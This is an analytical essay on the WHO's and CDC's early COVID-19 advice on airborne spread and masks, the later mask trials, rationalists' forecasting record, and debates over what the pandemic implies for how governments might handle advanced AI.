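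In the 1930s the engineer William Wells and his wife Mildred, a physician, revived the idea of airborne infection. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Wellses noted some people rejected the idea because it seemed like a return to the old theory of bad air. Alexander Langmuir, the CDC's first head of epidemiology, was also sceptical. In one study he and his collaborators reduced crowding in military barracks, found less disease, and counted this as evidence for droplets, though airborne spread would have produced the same result.

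A very laborious experiment, published in 1962, finally won the argument that tuberculosis was airborne. Wells and his colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three a month became infected. None became infected in a control group whose air had first passed under ultraviolet light. Most experts did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s.

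The 5-micrometre threshold in the WHO's 2020 briefs seems to have come from people confusing the size of particle that reaches the deepest part of the lung with the size that stays in the air. In the 1960s tuberculosis was the only disease widely accepted as airborne. It has to reach the deepest part of the lung to infect someone, and only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres get that far. Jimenez and colleagues put the real boundary between particles that float and particles that soon fall at around 100 micrometres, and Wells had published about the right figure in 1934. A particle 100 micrometres across has 8,000 times the volume of one that is 5 across.

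This history explains quite well why the WHO started 2020 believing in droplets, even without Alexander's senator. It also shows that a high standard of proof can't be the whole explanation, because the WHO applied that standard only to airborne transmission. Jimenez and colleagues cite a review, published just as the pandemic began, that found no direct evidence of large droplets transmitting any disease. Yet a review of airborne spread that the WHO commissioned in 2020 considered only whether researchers had recovered live virus from the air, which nobody has managed for measles or tuberculosis either. The "not guilty" comparison explains how "not shown to be airborne" became "NOT airborne", but not why the WHO accepted droplet transmission without requiring the same proof.

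By 2021, the fact that the WHO had inherited its mistake was becoming a weak excuse. Around the time the WHO first accepted that aerosols matter, one of its senior officials told an interviewer that it was promoting ventilation because "this virus can be airborne", but that it avoided using the word. The official had evidently stopped believing the old theory and had some other reason for avoiding the word.

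The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman suggested several reasons, mostly unflattering, for the WHO's delay in acknowledging airborne spread. He gave them in an email to Dyani Lewis, who was investigating the delay for *Nature*, and later published the email as *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* (Sandman, 2022). The WHO had raised the alarm over swine flu in 2009, but the pandemic proved mild, and politicians accused it of inventing a "fake pandemic" to help sell vaccines. Sandman thought the WHO was afraid of looking alarmist again, and airborne spread was the most frightening possibility.

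The WHO also found it hard to admit mistakes. In 2005 Sandman's wife, Jody Lanard, drafted six guidelines for how it should communicate during outbreaks, and its member states adopted five but rejected the one about acknowledging and apologising for mistakes. Sandman was kinder about the WHO's role in science. He thinks it exists to certify what most experts already believe, so it will always lag when knowledge is changing quickly, and he isn't sure it should do anything else.

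Money probably mattered too, because airborne precautions require respirators for staff and better ventilation in public buildings, while handwashing costs governments almost nothing. Alexander wrote in March 2020 that hospitals hated the idea of aerosol transmission because they would have to replace cheap surgical masks with respirators for many more diseases. Jimenez and colleagues also quote an adviser to a national government who said privately that "an approach is needed that will allow [us] to save face".

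There is much less evidence for these motives than for the scientific mistake. Sandman was not reporting from inside the WHO, and the adviser is anonymous and worked for someone else. The closest event to Alexander's imaginary scene came in September 2020, when the CDC posted a statement accepting airborne transmission and took it down three days later. But we can't tell from the removal who objected or why.

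The historians were not neutral either. Lidia Morawska, who led the scientists' appeal to the WHO in July 2020, co-wrote the Jimenez paper, as did Tufekci and Trisha Greenhalgh. Greenhalgh drew on Lewis's Nature investigation for a similarly severe account in *How Covid-19 spreads*.

Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist at the time, said of calling the virus airborne, "We should have done it much earlier, based on the available evidence", according to The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made at start*. She said this in late 2022, as she was leaving the post, and had no reason to take the critics' side. If the evidence was good enough at the time, the WHO can't defend the delay by citing its high standards of evidence. She also said the criticism was arguably unfair, since the WHO had recommended masks and ventilation anyway.

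Her explanation was organizational rather than political. In the interview, which Medical Brief reprinted from Science, she said that she was new to the job, that nobody had defined what a chief scientist does in a pandemic, and that the technical departments write the guidelines. The chief scientist therefore did not control the scientific content of the guidance.

That sounds like Yudkowsky's problem of information that can't reach the decision-maker, except that these scientists had credentials anyone could recognize. Those who tell their side in *COVID 19 and Airborne Transmission* (2023) came from places like Yale and the University of Leeds. But many of them were engineers and building scientists, whose expertise the WHO didn't think it needed, and Sandman observes that such people "weren't in the conversation" among virologists and epidemiologists.

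### Objections to the framework

Other countries had similar institutions and did better. A commenter on Mowshowitz's June post argued that civilization is present everywhere, so it can't explain why the United States did so badly. Another commenter replied that Mowshowitz meant one particular civilization. But Yudkowsky uses the term much more broadly, and one of his main examples is the Bank of Japan. A diagnosis of American government can't support conclusions about humanity in general. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more careful about the cause. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, written at the end of March 2020, he said that his faith in the CDC had been "catastrophically misplaced", but that he didn't know whether the cause was Trump, the United States or institutions everywhere.

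Mask advice varied between countries. The authorities in China, Hong Kong and Japan had the same trials available to them, and by March 2020 they were recommending masks in crowded places. One reply is that success didn't always come from better institutions. Tufekci wrote that Hong Kong's people, who remembered SARS and were already organised against an unpopular government, ended up "in effect saving themselves", as quoted in UNC SILS's *Zeynep Tufekci advocates mask wearing in open letter to U.S. Governors*. That helps explain Hong Kong's success, but it also suggests that recent experience of a similar disease matters a great deal, which is not one of Yudkowsky's causes.

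The CDC's quick reversal is a bigger problem for the framework. The agency changed its advice 17 days after Tufekci's article in the New York Times. Michael Basso, a CDC scientist who had been pushing for masks inside the agency, told the paper that her public criticism was the "tipping point". He was one official, and he already agreed with her. The CDC cited new studies of people without symptoms. Both accounts could be true, since the studies could have given the agency a reason to change its advice while Tufekci's criticism made it awkward not to.

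In Yudkowsky's theory, an inadequate equilibrium is stable, but the one behind the early mask advice gave way within weeks. Tufekci still saw a deeper dysfunction, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Zeynep Tufekci on the Sociology of The Moment*, because a programmer and sociologist had to speak up when credentialed experts didn't. She has a point, but a system that one newspaper article can help to shift is at most fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. The WHO's position on airborne spread fits his theory better, since it survived a public appeal from 239 scientists.

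Yudkowsky also warns that "sloppy cynicism will usually be wrong", and that people who look for inadequacy will find it whether or not it is there. His categories make it easy to find inadequacy that isn't there. He admits that he uses sleight of hand to fit cognitive bias under asymmetric information, and someone could do the same with Chapin's mistake.

His remedy is to ask what else a cynical theory predicts. For example, if babies died on soybean oil because their parents didn't care, few parents would have gone to much trouble for them. But some drove for hours every month to fetch the better formula, so the theory fails.

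If incentives explain the mask advice, experts who had no agency to protect and no supplies to manage should have got masks and aerosols right much sooner than officials did. But in February 2020 many of them had not. Tufekci was still telling readers not to worry if they couldn't find masks, and Sandman recalls that the researcher Lisa Brosseau got a lot of pushback when she urged more attention to aerosols in early March. This is evidence against incentives as the main cause in the early weeks, and for a mistake that most of the profession shared.

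Aaronson, by contrast, named medical experts who had been right very early, such as Scott Gottlieb and Michael Lin, and said that such people almost never held power at the CDC or the WHO. But when a commenter asked how many unofficial commentators had been wrong, Aaronson had no count. Alexander admitted that the same selection bias could have skewed his own impression that bloggers had beaten experts, though he said the same few bloggers had been right throughout. To settle the question, someone would have to collect and score all the predictions that officials and bloggers made in early 2020, including the forgotten ones.

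The WHO could have proved the framework wrong on airborne spread by responding to the kinds of evidence that had changed minds before. Animal experiments had established that tuberculosis was airborne, and outbreaks among people who never shared a room had established the same for measles. Jimenez and colleagues report that researchers published both kinds of evidence for COVID-19, and that the WHO resisted that conclusion for almost a year.

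## Did later evidence bear the critics out, and what does the case show about AI?

When the CDC changed its advice in April 2020, nobody had completed a trial of masks against COVID-19 in the general public. Several research teams have since done so, and their results partly support the critics.

### The mask trials

The first trial began in Denmark that same month. Henning Bundgaard and colleagues recruited about 6,000 adults, gave half of them surgical masks and advised that half to wear one whenever they left home. Few other Danes wore masks at the time, so the trial measured almost only how well masks protected the wearer. After a month, 1.8% of the mask group had been infected, compared with 2.1% of the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 46% reduction in the odds of infection to a 23% increase. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of infections, and fewer than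 half of the mask group said they had worn masks exactly as instructed.

A much larger trial, covering some 342,000 adults, took place in rural Bangladesh the following winter. Jason Abaluck, Mushfiq Mobarak and colleagues gave out free masks in about 300 villages, had people remind everyone to wear them, and compared the results with about 300 other villages. Proper mask-wearing was 13% in the comparison villages and 42% in the mask villages. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests were about 9% less common in the mask villages (0.68% of adults against 0.76%). The reduction was about 11% in villages given surgical masks. The team could not rule out that cloth masks had no effect.

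Because whole villages took part, the Bangladesh result reflects both wearer protection and source control. If the benefit grew in proportion to mask-wearing, a village where everyone wore a mask would have had about a third fewer infections, but that is an extrapolation. The result is fragile. Critics pointed out that the study counted 1,086 cases in the mask villages and 1,106 in the others, and that the rates differ mostly because it enrolled about 9% more people in the mask villages. Field staff knew which villages had masks, so uneven recruitment could explain some of the difference.

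In Norway, Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues asked half of 4,647 adults to wear a surgical mask in public places for two weeks in early 2023. They reported in 2024 that 8.9% of the mask group had symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others. But the participants reported their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, and the trial showed no clear difference in COVID-19 cases.

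Before the Norwegian result came out, Tom Jefferson and colleagues had pooled the earlier trials for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Their January 2023 review concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to flu-like or COVID-like illness. Their best estimate was 5% fewer illnesses, with a confidence interval from 16% fewer to 9% more. Most of the trials were about influenza. Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded that it was misleading to say the review showed masks don't work, because it had examined whether promoting masks slows infection and the results were inconclusive.

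Soares-Weiser was right about the statistics, because a confidence interval that includes a 16% reduction can't show that the reduction is zero. But the review is just as much a problem for officials who later promised too much. In September 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told a Senate committee that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine would, a claim that no trial has supported.

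Scott Alexander concluded in March 2020 that masks probably help somewhat, and this has held up reasonably well for surgical masks. Jerome Adams's claim that masks are "NOT effective" for the public has not held up. It is harder to say whether officials should have recommended masks that month, because the trial evidence is best for surgical masks, which hospitals needed, and weakest for homemade cloth masks, which were the critics' best practical proposal.

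Even a small benefit can justify a cheap precaution early in an epidemic. On 25 January 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that each infected person infected 2.6 others, according to *experts shmexperts* (2020), a blog post comparing experts' early statements with those of commentators. If masks had cut that number by a tenth, to 2.34, there would have been about 65% fewer new cases in the tenth round of infection, roughly seven weeks later. But the epidemic would still have been growing fast, and it would have reached the same size about a week later. An extra week would have been valuable in March 2020, which is a good reason to have recommended masks once there were enough for everyone, but it gives little reason to think that masks alone would have changed the course of the pandemic.

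### The rationalists' own record

*Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, the LessWrong post by van Nostrand and Babcock that doubted the CDC on masks, began with a complaint about the agency's advice on packages. On 4 March 2020 the CDC said there was "likely very low risk" from packages shipped from China over days or weeks, because coronaviruses survive poorly on surfaces. Van Nostrand and Babcock objected that a review had found coronaviruses still infectious after days on some materials, though nobody had tested cardboard. They granted that the CDC was "probably correct" about packages from China, but thought no experiment had shown that deliveries in general were safe.

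The CDC turned out to be right about parcels. In April 2021 it estimated that touching a contaminated surface generally carries less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection. Van Nostrand and Babcock's mistake was reasonable, and readers lost little more than some time wiping down their groceries. But the WHO made the same kind of mistake when it called surfaces a likely route of infection. Van Nostrand and Babcock treated the lack of proof that parcels were safe as a reason to worry about them, and on masks they treated the lack of proof as a poor reason to do nothing. That policy of caution is consistent, but it will lead people to worry about many things that turn out to be harmless.

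Looking back, van Nostrand counted eight claims. Five described things that had already happened, and she thought no new information had disproved them. In the other three, the CDC had been guessing. She judged that the CDC was right about packages and that she and Babcock were right about masks, and she found the third, on whether people leaving quarantine could still infect others, too ambiguous to score. She was assessing her own work, and she missed at least one error. To show that a virus can affect ethnic groups differently, the post had said that about 10% of Europeans are immune to HIV. About 10% carry one copy of the relevant gene variant, but strong resistance requires two copies, which only about 1% have.

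The post's strongest criticisms were about testing. As late as 29 February the CDC was reporting no community spread in the United States, but it was testing hardly anyone who could have revealed it. By 1 March only 472 tests had been done, the kits sent to local laboratories were unreliable, and federal rules kept other laboratories from using their own. These complaints have held up better than the one about packages, and they matter more than the one about masks, because officials can do little about an outbreak if they can't find the people who are infected.

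Some rationalists make the broader claim that people on LessWrong saw the pandemic coming before nearly everyone else. Yarrow Bouchard called this "a complete myth". She attacked the claim on 13 December 2025 in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, her thread on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps heavily with the rationalists. Within two days she had expanded her criticism into a full post.

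Bouchard compared the dates of mainstream and rationalist warnings. The New York Times reported on 2 February 2020 that many leading experts expected a pandemic. On 25 February the CDC warned Americans that everyday life might be severely disrupted, and San Francisco declared an emergency. The best-known LessWrong post urging people to prepare appeared on 28 February. When someone asked on the site that week whether a rationalist organisation should cancel its workshop, the top answer relied on CDC guidance. Even Mowshowitz wrote on 17 March that he "didn't expect it to be this bad".

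Several people disputed her comparison. Steven Byrnes said he learned from LessWrong that his life was about to change, weeks before his friends and colleagues in Massachusetts knew. He argued that the site deserved credit for doing far better than the general public, even if virologists and survivalists did as well. He added that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, had credited a rationalist essay with spurring him to act. Ben West had heard a different version of the claim, that rationalists were unusually willing to act on a small chance of disaster. His example was Wei Dai, a LessWrong regular who made a 700% return betting that the virus would be serious. Another commenter, Linch, pointed to posts and forecasts from late January and asked why one newspaper article should count for the mainstream when such examples did not count for the rationalists.

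Bouchard could cite polls in addition to the article. In one from 24 to 26 January, 37% of Americans said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the country. Linch considered this evidence much stronger than the rest. But it takes no effort to tell a pollster that you are concerned, and Bouchard acknowledged that people gave surprisingly high answers about Ebola and Zika too.

Both sides have a case, because they compare LessWrong with different people. In February 2020, the site was ahead of the typical American office but behind the earliest experts. Researchers at Imperial College were publishing estimates in January of how fast the virus spread. *experts shmexperts* compares these estimates with the tweets of the economist Robin Hanson, an early influence on the rationalists. By the first half of February, Hanson correctly expected the virus to spread widely. He deserves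 credit for that, but it doesn't show that outsiders had beaten the epidemiologists.

The most severe criticism came from a friend of the movement, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who researched biological risks at Oxford. In a podcast interview in April 2020, he said that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" in recognising the threat, but he also complained of a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity" in their discussions. He thought the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of them on the considerations that mattered, and that amateurs were rediscovering parts of textbook epidemiology. He leaned towards surgical masks for the public but thought cloth ones might do harm, since people would keep putting damp, contaminated masks back on. He cited a trial in which health workers given cloth masks did worse than the control group, though he admitted that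 many of the controls wore surgical masks. The Bangladesh trial later found no sign of such harm, but it did not vindicate the people who had been sure about cloth either.

The rationalists were about a month ahead of the CDC on masks. Shoppers who had emptied some North American stores of masks in January were also ahead of the CDC, though they had not read a review of the evidence. Van Nostrand later wished she had "sat down and made some hard predictions" at the time, which would have made her record easier to judge.

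### From the pandemic to AI

Some people cite the critics' record on COVID-19 as a credential in other fields. Replying to Bouchard in December 2025, Noah Birnbaum observed that claims of past forecasting success sometimes serve, openly or not, to support concern about AI. He wanted similar audits of other predictions, and pointed out that spotting a broad risk is different from being right about dates or mechanisms. Whether someone was early about the virus also doesn't determine whether they are right about AI.

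In a 2021 online discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, Yudkowsky made a separate argument, using the pandemic as evidence about how governments would respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The passage doesn't mention masks. His example was that the US Food and Drug Administration stopped hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests while the CDC's tests were giving bad results. He asked what rule of thumb could have predicted that. The best he had found was to expect "a flabbergasting level of incompetence", in some specific form that nobody could foresee. He thought it more likely than not that any given government would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020.

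Ngo suggested another lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous cost to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He said that hospital tests were well established, and that a government that cautious would have joined a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Ngo then asked what could have led anyone to forecast severe lockdowns in so many countries. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't forecast them and hadn't even realized they were an option.

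Ngo complained that Yudkowsky was picking the most pessimistic interpretation available, though he was not himself predicting that governments would handle AI well. The exchange about lockdowns supports him. A rule that predicts incompetence without specifying what kind will fit almost any blunder after it happens. It would have done badly on lockdowns, whatever their merits, and on vaccines, which companies developed in under a year with heavy government support. Ngo's rule has the opposite problem with gain-of-function research. He later noted that the United States had restricted it for a time before the pandemic, but that the ban "just didn't stick".

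Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI does not rest mainly on COVID-19. In another discussion with Ngo, he said that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well by the standards of earlier history, and that he expected doom from very few trends besides AGI. If he is right that AGI is unusually hard to control, governments could do as well as they did with nuclear weapons and still fail.

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founded by Yudkowsky, did cite the mask advice in an argument about AI. In 2022 he argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive AGI, and that their chances are linked because they all depend on general competence. As evidence of low competence, he cited a US government that had banned private COVID-19 tests, confiscated protective equipment bought by states, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He said his argument would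 fail if humanity became much more competent about AGI than it seemed to be about everything else.

Soares developed the point in a second post that year, about warning shots. A warning shot is a limited disaster that might prompt governments to prevent a larger one, and many people hope that some AI accident will serve as one. Soares replied that COVID-19 had already tested this hope. Early in 2021 he had told effective altruists to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. In his view, only a handful of enthusiasts supported gain-of-function research, and the pandemic had given governments ample reason to oppose it. AI has huge commercial backing, and the case for expecting catastrophe from it is more abstract. He saw little reason to expect governments to manage AI if they couldn't manage the easier problem of gain-of-function research after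 millions of deaths.

This is a better argument than a list of blunders, because it compares a warning with the response to it. But Soares gave little detail about what anyone had tried. One reply described how Congress had dropped $30 billion of proposed pandemic funding, partly because there was little public pressure. A British commenter said that influencing policy had been quite easy. Others listed warnings that governments had acted on, such as the year-2000 computer bug and the danger of loose Soviet nuclear weapons. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This was some response, but it fell far short of a global ban and came five years after the pandemic began. If an AI warning shot also takes five years to have an effect, the delay may matter more than the response.

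In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, used the pandemic to question whether AI would be safer if it improved gradually. Many people expected so, because society could learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all three advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. They had not applied the lessons of SARS. Many countries failed to stock up on protective equipment and tests in February, and articles were still comparing the virus to flu in March. She concluded that unless institutions improved, slow progress in AI might not be much safer than fast progress. She called the analogy speculative and said the pandemic had changed her own view of the risk only slightly.

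Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if they had several years to respond to AI. He conceded, though, that a slow-moving problem might never put governments into crisis mode. He also argued that AI developers can study failures in weak systems and fix the causes before building powerful ones, whereas nobody can stop new diseases from arising. Krakovna answered that societies can at least make pandemics rarer, for instance with safer laboratories. Shah's third argument was that the pandemic had posed many new problems, but when another commenter pointed out that governments had failed at familiar ones too, he conceded that new problems didn't really explain the failure.

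Differences between countries also complicate the pessimists' case. One LessWrong commenter put a good early response at one or two standard deviations above the typical government's, which in a normal distribution means between one government in six and one in forty-four, so some governments could respond sensibly. Another replied that the virus was an easier test than AI, because people had met similar diseases before, good masks and closed borders cost relatively little, and a virus can't plan against the people fighting it. Taiwan could also protect its own people while other countries floundered, but a careful government gets much less protection if another allows a dangerous AI to be built. Still, governments often copy one another, so one good example may spread.

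### How much one piece of advice can add

The mask advice is weak evidence for any of this, mainly because critics picked it out after it had gone wrong. Suppose a good health agency gets one important decision in ten wrong, a bad one gets four in ten wrong, and each makes twenty such decisions in a crisis. The good agency still has an 88% chance of making at least one serious mistake, and the bad one is almost certain to. If you thought an agency equally likely to be good or bad, learning that it had made at least one such mistake should raise the probability that it is bad only from 50% to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the number of mistakes an agency made matters much more than whether it made a memorable one.

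Soares's three examples support his argument somewhat, but they aren't three independent tests of it, because they come from one country in the same few months and two of them resulted from the same equipment shortage. The mask advice is also the least clear-cut of the three, since later trials suggest that the benefit officials passed up was modest.

The evidence is even weaker when applied to AI. The CDC's mask advice depended on old influenza trials, hospital supplies and emerging evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Decisions about AI will involve different agencies and much larger commercial interests. The most applicable failures are those that persisted after the facts were available, such as the WHO's long resistance to the word "airborne" or the weak response to gain-of-function research. The CDC, by contrast, reversed its mask advice within weeks of its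 critics' first objections.
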